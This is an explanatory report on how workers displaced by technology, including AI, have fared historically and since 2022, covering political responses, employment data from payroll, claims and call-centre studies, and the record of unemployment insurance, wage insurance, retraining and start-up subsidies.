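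Unemployed people can vote less than others even if losing a job makes people more likely to vote. Suppose 60 percent of people prone to unemployment usually vote, compared with 80 percent of everyone else. If losing a job raises their turnout to 63 percent, they still vote much less than everyone else.

Hernandez Martinez, Krolikowski and McCallum (2026), in *From Pink Slips to Polling Stations*, matched about 85,000 notices that American employers filed before closures and large layoffs with county election results from 1996 to 2024. After a big announcement, Republicans received fewer votes and Democrats more, and overall turnout fell. The shift between parties came from changes in who turned out rather than from people switching parties. It appeared in elections for many offices, and the decline of manufacturing did not explain it.

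This is nearly the opposite of the result for robots and imports. That may be partly because a notice is sudden and affects the next election, whereas robots and imports weakened local economies over years, during which people moved away, changed their news sources and got new candidates to choose from. The notices also cover every kind of employer and every cause of layoff. Past cases therefore support conflicting predictions about how technological layoffs would affect an election.

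A few displaced workers join political parties or run for office. In Brazil, Barros and Schmeißer linked records of mass layoffs to party membership lists and candidacies for local office. Losing a job raised the chance of newly joining a party by more than 12 percent, and the chance of running for office by 6 percent at the next local election and 28 percent at the two after that. These are increases on small numbers. If 5 in every 1,000 similar workers would have run anyway, a 28 percent rise adds only one or two more. A council seat also pays a salary, so some may have run to replace their lost wages.

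### Did displacement ever bring down a government?

Technological displacement has not clearly brought down any government by itself, though it has sometimes been one of several pressures. The Duke of Wellington's government fell in November 1830, during the Swing riots, but because he had refused to reform Parliament and then lost a vote on the royal finances. The riots may have had more influence on the 1831 election. Caprettini and Voth cite work by Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck, who found that places near the riots were more likely to elect reformers. Those reformers helped to pass the Great Reform Act of 1832, which gave the vote to many middle-class men but almost no farm labourers.

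In 1844, linen and cotton weavers in Silesia, then part of Prussia, attacked the houses of merchants who had cut weavers' pay as machine-made cloth took sales from handwoven cloth. Soldiers shot and killed eleven people. German artisans also broke machines during the revolutions of 1848, but those revolutions followed two years of failed harvests and high food prices, and in most places the middle classes led them.

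The collapse of German democracy in 1933 is the most serious case in which unemployment helped to destroy a political system. The Depression, not machines, caused the job losses. Even in this case, unemployed people were not the Nazis' main source of votes. In a 2008 article in the *Journal of Economic History*, Gary King and three colleagues found that people at high risk of unemployment leaned towards the Communists. The Nazis gained most among groups such as shopkeepers and small farmers, who were getting poorer but were unlikely to be out of work. These groups look much like Kurer's routine workers. Albania's government fell in 1997 because people had lost their savings, not their jobs.

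### Displacement without a revolt

Most technological displacement has led to no unrest. Dial telephones left many older operators without work but caused no riots. Millions of people left southern cotton farms after 1940, and railway telegraphers and dockers also lost their work in these decades. Frey and colleagues attribute the lack of unrest to growing factories and rising education, which let most American workers move to better-paid jobs. This is consistent with the weaker link between machines and riots near English mill towns.

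Hand spinners had even fewer alternatives than the threshers, yet they rioted little after 1779. They worked at home, scattered across thousands of villages, and did not all lose their work at once. The threshers worked in gangs in a farmer's barn, knew which machine had cost them their winter wages, and could walk to it in an evening.

Caprettini and Voth say unrest over technology has been rare so far, and their account of the Swing riots helps explain why. Threshing was the main source of winter income for the largest group of workers in most English counties, and threshing machines needed only horses, women and boys, so they created no better jobs for the men. Modern employers have more often cut routine jobs by hiring fewer people, so young Germans who never got factory jobs because of robots had no employer to protest against.

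## Are workers displaced by AI taking the same routes?

Nobody yet knows where most people displaced by artificial intelligence (AI) have gone, because hardly anyone has tracked them. The best figures cover job cuts that employers blame on AI and the hiring of young people in occupations where AI can do much of the work. Researchers have mainly traced the next jobs of call-centre staff, many of whom have moved to jobs at a similar or lower level, as telephone operators did.

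### Job cuts that employers blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that companies hire to help laid-off staff find work, counts the job cuts that US employers announce each month. Its total for November 2026 was 75,321, up 71 percent from October (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). Employers attributed 20,992 of these cuts, or 28 percent, to AI, compared with about 1,300 in October, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (CFi.CN, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same figures.

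One company can cause much of a jump like that. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, their highest monthly total since at least 2012, and Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, had more cuts than any other state. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that reported the cuts, as saying that such companies were "tying AI and automation to long-term plans". Many of the jobs counted in November will therefore probably disappear over several years, some of them when people retire.

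Employers have blamed AI for 214,218 announced job cuts since 2023, when Challenger began recording it as a separate reason. About 72,000 of those came from 2023 to 2025, and the other two-thirds came in the first eleven months of 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 7.4 million displaced Americans from 2023 to 2025, so the cuts blamed on AI equal about 1 percent of that total. This comparison is rough, because small employers seldom announce layoffs and some announced cuts never happen.

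Employers also have reasons to mention AI or keep quiet about it. Investors may prefer to hear about automation than about falling sales. In the first eleven months of 2026, cuts blamed on AI rose 160 percent from a year earlier, while announced cuts of all kinds fell 41 percent. AI may have become a more common cause, but some companies may also have blamed it for cuts they would have made anyway. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reported in October that labour market data gave little support to employers' explanations. The government researchers who studied plant closures in the 1960s had the same trouble separating the effects of machines from other causes.

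### Young people who were never hired

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records, which don't depend on what employers say. The records come from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms, and follow firms that together had between 3.5 and 5 million employees from January 2021 to June 2026. The study ranks occupations by how far a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could do or speed up their tasks, and divides them into five groups. The table shows how employment changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

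| Group | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All workers | up 6% |
| All workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations | up 4% |
| Ages 22 to 25, three least exposed fifths | up 10% |
| Ages 22 to 25, two most exposed fifths | down 11% |
| Ages 22 to 25, all occupations | down 2% |
| Ages 35 to 40, all occupations | up 11% |

Young workers have 19 percent fewer jobs exposed to AI than they would if those jobs had grown as fast as others. Every 100 of these jobs became 89 rather than 110. This shortfall has widened from 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable shortfall, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of displacement across the whole economy.

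Almost all of the shortfall came from reduced hiring. Young people in exposed occupations left or lost their jobs less often than before, and this rate fell at least as much as it did for young people in the least exposed occupations. Most of those affected are therefore members of later cohorts who were not hired, rather than displaced workers. The same was true of the young Germans who never got factory jobs because of robots, but they had new service jobs to go to. In the American data, growth in the less exposed occupations made up for most, but not all, of the lost jobs.

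Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked at how people use Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to the model. There was no similar drop in occupations where people mostly use the model to help with their own work, and employment of workers over 40 tended to rise there. This difference is the best reason to think AI caused the drop, because high interest rates or the end of remote work would not obviously produce it.

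There are also good reasons for doubt. Comparing only occupations with similar shares of college graduates cuts the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations from about 18 percentage points to 9. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well leaves a gap of 8 points, which could be due to chance. Graduates may be having a bad few years for some other reason, or AI may be hurting them because it does what colleges teach. Exposed and unexposed occupations had also begun to diverge before ChatGPT was released. In American unemployment insurance records, the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations started rising in early 2022. The gap is smaller in national surveys than at ADP's clients, which tend to be large firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

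### Why Danish firms show no effect

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) instead asked whether firms and workers that actually use chatbots have fared differently from those that don't. Their latest survey reached 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, such as customer support, software development and office clerking, at 7,000 workplaces. They linked the answers to government records of pay and hours.

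Two years after ChatGPT's release, chatbot users earned about as much and worked about as many hours as similar non-users. The estimates rule out an average effect above 2 percent in either direction. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots hired and lost people, including young people, at the same rates as other workplaces.

Employment of young workers in occupations exposed to AI had nevertheless fallen in Denmark too. Humlum and Vestergaard found that firms using chatbots contributed no more to the fall than firms that didn't.

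An invented example shows how both studies can be right. Two accounting firms each used to hire 20 trainees a year. One buys a chatbot and now hires 16. The other buys nothing, but its partners expect software to do trainees' work soon, so it also hires 16. Trainee jobs have fallen by a fifth, and a comparison of accounting with nursing would show the drop. A comparison of the two firms would find no effect from the chatbot. It would also find none if both firms had cut hiring because of high interest rates, so the Danish result weakens the case that AI caused the drop but doesn't rule it out.

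The dates also matter, because the Danish records stop in December 2024, when most people used AI by typing questions into a chatbot. The American records run 18 months longer, and the gap grew over that time.

Some Danish chatbot users changed occupation, often to computer support or office work, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. Displaced workers who switch occupations usually see the opposite, but most of these people chose to move.

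### Are established workers losing their jobs?

Unemployment insurance claims come closer to counting displaced workers. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims by exposure to AI, using the old occupation that Californians pick from a menu when they apply. Workers from highly exposed occupations made 30.3 percent of claims in 2023 to 2025, compared with 27.8 percent in 2017 to 2019. Hyman and colleagues do not consider the overall increase statistically significant, and they found no statewide surge up to May 2026.

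Claims did rise among college graduates from exposed occupations, in the San Francisco Bay Area and in technology industries, and they stayed above pre-pandemic levels. AI may not be the main reason, because technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. However, Hyman and colleagues find it hard to explain why those cutbacks would still be raising claims in 2026.

Claims can rise without more layoffs. Many people who quickly find a new job never apply for benefits, so when employers are slower to hire, more of the people who lose jobs may apply. That would fit the ADP records, in which hiring slowed but people did not lose jobs more often. Californians also need recent earnings to qualify, so these figures leave out graduates who never found a first job.

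In the national survey of displaced workers, people from occupations exposed to AI did not clearly have more trouble finding work. In January 2026, 69.2 percent of long-tenured workers displaced from sales and office jobs were working again, compared with 65.2 percent of those from service jobs such as cleaning and cooking. The Bureau of Labor Statistics regards this difference as small. However, unemployment among displaced professionals had risen to 20.4 percent. The survey covers layoffs of every kind, and it came before two-thirds of the cuts that employers have blamed on AI. The next survey is due in January 2028.

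### Call centres

AI can do some or all of the work of answering customers' questions, a job that employs millions of people. *Where will call center workers go*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the cost of a call at $2 to $10 with a person and pennies with an AI agent. It also notes that some companies soon rehired the call center staff they had dismissed, and that customers strongly preferred to talk to people.

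The world's call centres employ 5.3 percent fewer people than at their peak in December 2023, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce-data company Revelio Labs. Headcount fell from a year earlier in each of the last eight quarters, after 62 quarters without such a fall. The decline started in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to grow in step with other office work, but after ChatGPT's release it stalled or shrank while other office work kept growing.

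Revelio Labs also traced where people went in those middle-income countries. Half of those who moved took other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. Only 10.8 percent moved into technical support, software or similar work, where median pay was 7 to 13 percent higher. About two-fifths went into other kinds of work.

These are the most direct figures on where workers from an AI-exposed occupation have gone, but they cover everyone who moved, including people who quit as well as those who were laid off, and call centres have always had high turnover. The percentages also leave out anyone who stopped working or turned to informal work, the usual fallback in poorer countries. To find out what AI changed, researchers would need to compare these moves with those of people who left call centres before 2022.

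The Philippines, which along with India is one of the two largest centres of outsourced office work, seems to contradict the global trend. Its contact centres and related business services added about 60,000 workers in 2025 and now employ 1.68 million, according to industry association figures in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Work may be moving there from richer countries. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that AI makes it easier to trade labour between countries because it reduces language barriers. If a company replaces a call centre of 1,000 people in Ohio with one of 700 in Manila that uses AI tools, the Philippines gains 700 jobs, but total employment falls by 300.

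AI may have displaced some workers in the Philippines even though the industry there is growing. American telephone companies employed more operators in 1930 than in 1920, even as dial equipment put many operators out of work. The Philippine industry has cut its best-case target for total employment in 2028 from 2.5 million to 2.14 million. Reaching the new target would take growth of about 4 percent a year, close to the recent rate, so the industry may have set the old one too high. American proposals to discourage companies from sending calls abroad are a separate threat.

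### Freelancing and training AI

No published study appears to have followed laid-off professionals into freelancing or new businesses since chatbots spread. The European finding that workers in AI-exposed jobs were more likely to become solo self-employed, and the American finding that they weren't, both rely on measures from before then. The evidence is better on what happens to the freelance market they would enter.

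In a 2024 article in *Organization Science*, Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou studied freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for individual projects. After ChatGPT appeared, freelancers in the most affected occupations, such as writing and editing, got 2 percent fewer jobs a month than other freelancers and earned 5 percent less. Freelancers with the best records were not protected from these losses.

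Demand fell further than these figures suggest. In a 2025 article in *Management Science*, Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu found that within about eight months, advertisements for work that AI could easily do, including writing and coding, fell 21 percent relative to work that relied more on manual skills. Freelancers already on a platform can partly make up for this by bidding for other projects. The remaining projects in the affected fields were more complex and paid better, but more people competed for each one. A newly laid-off copywriter with no ratings or past clients on the site would struggle in that market. Both articles cover the early period after ChatGPT's release, and the models have improved a great deal since.

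AI companies also pay professionals to write examples and grade models' answers. Mercor, which recruits for this work, said in October 2025 that it had more than 30,000 contractors, paid them over $85 an hour on average, and paid out about $1.5 million a day in total. That averages about $50 a day per contractor, or roughly 35 minutes of work. If the figures are right, most of its contractors were earning extra money rather than replacing a salary.

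Less specialised data work pays far less. In a 2025 survey of 160 Americans who do it, the Communications Workers of America union and the campaign group TechEquity found median pay of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or about $22,600 a year. People who answer a union's survey may be unhappier than most. Neither source shows how many of these workers had been laid off, or how long the work lasts once a model has learned the task.

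### Office work and driving as refuges

Workers displaced in the past often moved into a growing occupation. Young women who could no longer become telephone operators, for example, became typists and secretaries. Office work is a less promising option now. Finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services normally add jobs steadily outside recessions, but they lost jobs on net over the three years to early 2026, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). AI threatens to reduce office jobs further, though the decline began well before AI could have caused it.

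Half of the former call-centre workers in Revelio's data ended up in customer service, sales or office work. Customer service is exposed to the same technology as the jobs they left. The trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2025) reports that American government economists forecast a mild decline in customer service representatives, from about 2.8 million in 2024 to 2.7 million in 2034, or 5 percent.

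Driving jobs are less secure than the statistics suggest. Hyman and colleagues list heavy truck drivers among the least exposed occupations, but their measures cover only language models, and a different kind of AI drives cars. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, said in April 2025 that its driverless taxis were giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week in American cities. Uber was arranging about 36 million trips and deliveries a day worldwide at the time, so driverless taxis were taking a tiny share of the work. Waymo has since opened in more cities. Human drivers in those cities may lose fares before many of them lose the work altogether, much as Chinese drivers did when too many people joined the apps.

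Hands-on care is more protected from AI for now. Hyman and colleagues put nursing assistants in the low-exposure group, and young Americans' employment grew in the less exposed occupations as a whole. A laid-off 50-year-old accountant could probably get a job as a nursing assistant, but that would clearly be occupational downgrading.

### How AI compares with earlier waves

Businesses have adopted AI faster than earlier machines. According to figures cited by Hyman and colleagues, the share of businesses using AI rose from under 10 percent in 2022 to over 50 percent by February 2026. Dial telephones and mechanical cotton pickers each took decades to spread, while an office can start using a chatbot in an afternoon.

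So far, jobs have not disappeared faster than in past waves. Call centres lost 5.3 percent of their jobs in under three years, while the American occupations that technology hit hardest in the past lost an average of 25 percent in five years. Fast adoption still matters for workers, because a skill could lose its value at every employer at about the same time. By contrast, a weaver in Dunfermline could keep making patterned tablecloths for decades after power looms had taken over plain cotton.

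AI could also affect far more kinds of work at once. In November 2022, 57 percent of the 22-to-25-year-olds in the ADP records worked in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI. Hand spinning and telephone operating had each occupied a far smaller share of people. But exposure only describes what AI could do or speed up. Many exposed workers may never lose anything, and how widely jobs will be lost is still a prediction.

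The clearest difference so far is education. Most hand spinners, threshers and cotton pickers had little schooling. Among Californians who claimed unemployment benefits between 2023 and 2025, 46 percent of those from highly exposed occupations had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 6 percent of those from the least exposed. Graduates used to recover better than other displaced workers, partly because they could move up into analytical work. If AI takes over much of that work, a degree will protect them less, but nobody has yet followed enough displaced graduates to know.

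Forecasts of AI's effects differ widely, and Humlum and Vestergaard contrast two of them. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, which would leave most jobs much as they are. American unemployment was 4.1 percent in October 2026, according to Inland News Today, but Amodei's forecast extends to 2030.

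## Which policies have cushioned displaced workers?

Wage insurance, which pays displaced workers part of the gap between their old wage and a lower new one, has stronger evidence behind it than any other policy tried for them. The United States closed its only national wage insurance programme to newly displaced workers in 2022. Unemployment benefits, retraining and help with starting a business have a more mixed record. Most of the research follows people who lost jobs to imports or for any reason, and hardly any of it covers technological displacement alone.

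### Income during the search

Unemployment insurance replaces part of a lost wage for a limited time, up to 26 weeks in most American states. In a 1997 article in the *American Economic Review*, Jonathan Gruber compared states and years with different benefit levels. He estimated that a family's food spending fell by about 7 percent when the head of the household lost a job, and would have fallen by about 22 percent without benefits.

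Benefits do make people slower to find work, which is the usual objection to them, but not by much. In a 2016 article in the same journal, Johannes Schmieder, Till von Wachter and Stefan Bender studied Germans close to the ages at which workers qualified for longer benefits. Six more months of benefits kept people out of work for roughly one extra month.

A bigger weakness of unemployment insurance is that the payments stop long before workers' losses do. *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?* (Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, 2005) points out that the insurance does nothing about lower pay in the next job. Americans who lose their jobs can also lose their health insurance, and can keep the old plan only by paying the employer's share as well as their own. The economist Edwards (2026) considers this the main obstacle to any long-term American programme for the unemployed.

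Dismissal pay, which some American employers already offered in the 1920s, gives workers a lump sum. In Austria, people laid off after at least three years with an employer received two months' pay. David Card, Raj Chetty and Andrea Weber compared workers just above and just below that threshold in a 2007 article in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. The payment lowered the rate at which people found jobs by 8 to 12 percent, so they searched longer, but the jobs they eventually took were no better. Dismissal pay also goes to people with long service, and a bankrupt employer may not be able to pay it.

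Under short-time work, an employer cuts everyone's hours instead of laying people off, and the government replaces part of the lost wages. Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais studied Italy's scheme after the 2008 financial crisis. Firms that could use it cut hours sharply but kept many more staff than similar firms that could not. Most of the gain in employment disappeared when the subsidy ended. This seriously limits the scheme's use against technological displacement, because a task that a machine has taken over doesn't return to the employee when sales recover. But employers have tended to make automation layoffs during downturns, so the scheme might at least delay some of them until other firms are hiring.

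### Lower pay afterwards

American wage insurance was part of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme for people who lost jobs because of imports or because production had moved abroad. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, studied the version that began in 2009. Workers had to be at least 50 when they started the new job, and it could pay no more than $50,000 a year. The government then paid half the gap between the old wage and the new one for up to two years, with a limit of $10,000 in total. The two years began when the worker found a job or when unemployment benefits ran out, whichever came first. (The limits were slightly higher until 2011.)

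A worker who moved from a $50,000 job to a $40,000 one would get $5,000 a year for two years, for a total of $45,000 a year before tax. The other cases in the table show where the rules cut the payment.

| Old pay | New pay | Half the gap, per year | Total received |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $40,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| $50,000 | $40,000, in a job found six months after benefits ran out | $5,000 | $7,500 |
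| $50,000 | $25,000 | $12,500 | $10,000, in under ten months |
| $90,000 | $60,000 | $15,000 | nothing, because the new job pays over $50,000 |

Because eligibility depended on age, Hyman and colleagues could compare workers who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50. Their data covered 76,500 workers at about 1,000 firms. Disability insurance also becomes easier to get at 50, which would on its own lower employment among the older group. To remove this effect, they measured the same age gap among workers whose applications for trade assistance the government had rejected, and subtracted it.

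Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years, but this advantage disappeared after four years. Over the four years, they earned over $18,000 more, not counting the payments, which is roughly a quarter more than the $69,000 or so earned by workers just too young to qualify.

Hyman and colleagues found no sign that wage insurance led people to settle for worse jobs, even though it pays more when the new wage is lower. Eligible workers returned to work about three months sooner. Because employers offer less to people who have been out of work longer, they argue, the quicker return roughly offset the effect of being less choosy. The scheme did not lead people into new industries or new places, though its backers had hoped it would.

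The government also gained more than it spent. For each eligible worker, it spent roughly $3,000 on wage insurance and gained about $10,800 from extra tax and lower spending on unemployment benefits. A little over half of the gain came from the lower benefit spending. Workers in the trade programme could draw unemployment benefits for much longer than ordinary claimants, so the saving would be smaller for ordinary claimants, but the extra tax alone should still cover the cost. By comparison, other studies value unemployment insurance at between 40 cents and a dollar for each dollar it costs the government.

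These results come from a very small scheme. Fewer than 0.3 percent of people making new unemployment claims were eligible, so the scheme hardly affected anyone else's chances of finding work. In a national scheme, subsidised workers might take jobs that other people would have got, and employers who knew about the subsidy might offer lower wages.

Participation also seems to depend heavily on the rules. A Canadian trial paid 75 percent of the gap between workers' old and new wages but required them to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, and few people used it. Germany made workers apply before they started the new job, and few took part there either. In the American scheme, over 40 percent of eligible workers who found jobs took longer than the 26 weeks allowed in the Canadian trial.

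Congress let the whole Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) programme lapse. The U.S. Department of Labor says it has been unable to certify newly displaced workers since 1 July 2022. Its *TAA Termination Impacts* (2024) counted 3,110 people still receiving help in September 2023.

### Lost skills

Most of the trade programme's participants were in retraining. The programme paid for their courses and extended their unemployment benefits while they studied. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, tested its effects using differences between the Department of Labor investigators who handled applications. Each group's application was assigned to an investigator, and some investigators approved far more cases than others, so similar groups of workers from the same industry could get different decisions by chance.

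Hyman followed about 300,000 workers. Those who retrained gave up roughly $10,000 in income while studying, but ten years later they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who did not retrain. About a third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from working more. In areas with high unemployment, retrained workers were about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another local labour market and 28 points more likely to change industry.

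But the yearly gain had shrunk to zero by the tenth year. It faded only in states with short courses, and Hyman suspects that these courses taught skills that soon went out of date. He puts the programme's annual rate of return at between zero and 9 percent.

A 2012 evaluation that the Department of Labor commissioned from the research firm Mathematica reached the opposite conclusion. It estimated a net cost to society of $53,802 per participant, according to *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026). After four years, participants had caught up with other unemployed workers in pay and employment but had not made up for the time they spent in class.

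Part of the disagreement is about how long to track workers' earnings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training costs someone $15,000 in lost earnings over two years and then raises their pay by $7,000 a year. After four years they are $1,000 behind, and after eight they are $27,000 ahead. Card, Jochen Kluve and Weber found a similar pattern in 2018 when they combined over 200 studies of programmes for the unemployed. The average effect was close to zero in the short run and grew two to three years after the programme ended, especially for training.

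Timing also mattered because Mathematica's trainees had lost their jobs shortly before the Great Recession and finished their courses during it. Its comparison group was weaker than Hyman's, because it was made up of unemployed people who looked similar in the data but hadn't joined the programme.

Studies also disagree about the effects of training. *Further Education During Unemployment* (2023) found that people who enrolled were more likely to be working four years later, but that those with jobs probably earned little more per week. A Danish study it cites found the same for classroom courses. Such training helps people who can't get hired much more than people who can find work only at two-thirds of their old wage.

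Even good training usually replaces only part of a displaced worker's lost pay. If a course raises yearly pay by 10 percent of its cost, which is a generous assumption, a $20,000 course would add $2,000 a year. That price is about what the trade programme spent on two years of tuition. Closing a gap of $10,000 a year would take $100,000 of training.

Sweden relies more on early advice. Unions and employers there run job security councils, which employers fund with a small percentage of their payroll. An adviser can start working with people as soon as they receive notice, often months before the job ends, and nobody has to show why the employer is cutting staff. The OECD reported in 2015 that about 85 percent of Sweden's displaced workers found new work within a year, one of the highest rates among the countries it compared. That figure has no comparison group, and a strong Swedish job market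 might explain much of it. The councils do little for temporary staff and others with weak ties to an employer.

### Starting a business

Germany has paid unemployed people to start businesses on a large scale. One scheme paid them the equivalent of their unemployment benefit for six months, plus a contribution to social insurance. Another paid a smaller amount for up to three years. Marco Caliendo and Steffen Künn followed participants in both schemes for nearly five years (*Journal of Public Economics*, 2011). At the end, over 80 percent of participants were in work. They were much more likely to have a job or business than similar unemployed people who had not taken part, and they had higher incomes.

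That is the best evidence that such subsidies raise incomes, but it does not come from a randomised trial, and people with a workable business idea and the nerve to try it may have done better even without a subsidy. A later German study by Caliendo and three colleagues compared subsidised founders with founders who had not been unemployed. After 19 months the subsidised businesses were slightly more likely to have survived, but they lagged in income, growth and innovation.

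From 2002, France reduced the risk of starting a business for unemployed people by letting them return to their unemployment benefits if it failed and keep part of them while it earned little. Johan Hombert, Antoinette Schoar, David Sraer and David Thesmar reported in the *Journal of Finance* in 2020 that the reform led many more people to start firms, and that the new firms grew and survived about as well as earlier ones. But existing firms employed fewer people as a result, so it is much less clear that the reform increased the total number of jobs.

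Randomized trials in the United States are less encouraging. Project GATE offered free business training and advice to a random half of more than 4,000 applicants between 2003 and 2005. Robert Fairlie, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman found that it raised business ownership at first, particularly among unemployed applicants, but had no lasting effect on ownership and no effect on earnings. GATE offered training without an income, so the German results may come more from the months of financial support than from anything founders learned.

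### Gig and informal work

According to Equitable Growth, a Washington research organisation, independent contractors in the United States usually aren't covered by state unemployment insurance because it depends on payroll taxes from employers. One response is portable benefits, where a company pays into an account that the worker owns and keeps from one client to the next. In a pilot that began in Pennsylvania in 2024, the delivery company DoorDash contributed 4 percent of what drivers earned before tips. A driver who earned $15,000 a year before tips would get $600, far too little to pay for health insurance. Unions worry that companies will offer these accounts instead of employee status.

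Hyman and colleagues suggest that private insurers don't sell wage insurance partly because the people most likely to buy it are those who expect to lose their jobs. Voluntary insurance for the self-employed, including gig workers, would attract the same people, and its price would rise until others left. Compulsory contributions avoid this problem, but they take money from people who already earn little.

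Brazil's simple registration scheme keeps contributions low, which makes it a good model for insuring people who already work informally. There is less reason to think it improves the prospects of someone who has just lost a factory job.

### Protection from fraud

US rules require many sellers of business opportunities to give buyers a disclosure document at least seven days before they sign or pay, but the rules mostly exclude multi-level marketing companies. Requiring all of these companies to report the full distribution of members' income after expenses would give displaced workers much better information than the companies' own statements do.

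The evidence for enforcement is stronger. In the 1990s the federal government cut off student aid to for-profit colleges whose former students often defaulted on their loans. Stephanie Cellini, Rajeev Darolia and Lesley Turner found that enrolment at these colleges fell by 68 percent. Nearby community colleges gained 60 to 70 percent as many students as the for-profits lost, and those students were less likely to default. Most people still got training because there was a cheaper college nearby.

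Refunds help less. The multi-level marketing company Herbalife paid $200 million to settle with the FTC in 2016, and the agency divided it among nearly 350,000 people. They received less than $600 each on average, years after many of them had lost the money. Money lost to task scams is even harder to recover. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims of bank-transfer fraud up to £85,000, but the rule does not cover the cryptocurrency payments that these scams rely on.

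### Which tools would work for AI?

The trade programme's history shows the risk of making workers prove why they lost their jobs. Leibenluft reports that the government rejected all 26 applications it received in roughly the first six years after Congress created the programme in 1962. The approval rate reached 81 percent in 1980, then fell below 15 percent over the next two years under a new administration. Chinese imports may have eliminated as many as 2 million US jobs in the early and mid-2000s. Between 2004 and 2006, the programme covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training.

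Hyman's study was possible only because investigators disagreed so much, which is good evidence that the test was arbitrary. The investigators could at least check import figures, but there is often no such record for AI.

Rejected applications for help may also have made people angrier. The political scientist Yotam Margalit found that in the 2004 election, job losses caused by foreign competition reduced the president's vote more than other job losses did. The effect was larger in places where the government had rejected a higher share of applications.

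The table compares the main tools on the points that matter most if AI displaces a large number of people.

| Tool | Needs proof of cause? | How quickly could it grow? | If many occupations shrink together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance | no | quickly, as every state runs it | still pays, but for longer and with fewer contributors |
| Short-time work | no | fairly quickly, as many states have a scheme | delays layoffs without preventing them |
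| Wage insurance | only if lawmakers tie it to a cause | fairly quickly, using existing wage records | needs vacancies, and costs more as new wages fall |
| Retraining | only if lawmakers tie it to a cause | slowly, as colleges need teachers and places | few growing occupations to train for |
| Start-up help | no | fairly quickly | founders compete for the same customers |

The last column is the hardest to judge from past programmes, because nearly all were small compared with their local job markets. A French experiment gives some idea of the effects of larger ones. Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and three colleagues varied the share of young jobseekers who received intensive help across 235 areas. People who got the help found stable jobs faster, but partly at the expense of those who didn't, especially where jobs were scarce.

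*Too fast to adjust* (2026) models the same problem. The faster displaced workers arrive in the sector that absorbs them, the lower its wage falls, and the less each of them gains by moving there. An invented example shows the effect on wage insurance. Suppose a million nursing assistants earn $40,000 each, and pay falls by 1 percent for every 2 percent increase in their number. If 20,000 displaced office workers join them, pay falls by 1 percent, to $39,600. If 200,000 join, it falls by 10 percent, to $36,000. Someone who used to earn $50,000 would then receive $7,000 a year in wage insurance, 40 percent more than the $5,000 due at the original wage. The original nursing assistants would each lose $4,000 a year and receive nothing, because they never lost their jobs.

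The income limit in the old American scheme would also exclude many of the people whose jobs AI threatens. A software developer whose pay drops from $120,000 to $70,000 has lost far more than most factory workers, but still earns too much to qualify. Raising the limit would help more graduates, but it would be harder to justify to the warehouse workers who help pay for the scheme.

### Proposals in 2026

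Members of Congress have proposed many bills, but none of the main ones has passed. The largest on benefits is the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, which Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced in October with Chuck Schumer, Michael Bennet and Elizabeth Warren. According to *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026), the bill would set national minimum standards for unemployment benefits and create an allowance for jobseekers outside the system, including gig workers. Workers displaced by technology could get up to 26 more weeks of support while they retrain.

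Benefits under the bill could last 52 weeks once the unemployment rate reached 8.5 percent. That is more than twice the rate in November 2026, so the extension would not help a bookkeeper who loses her trade while the rest of the economy is doing well. She would get the extra retraining support only if someone could establish that technology caused her job loss. Blake thought the bill's chances were poor because Republicans controlled the committee it had to pass. Unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

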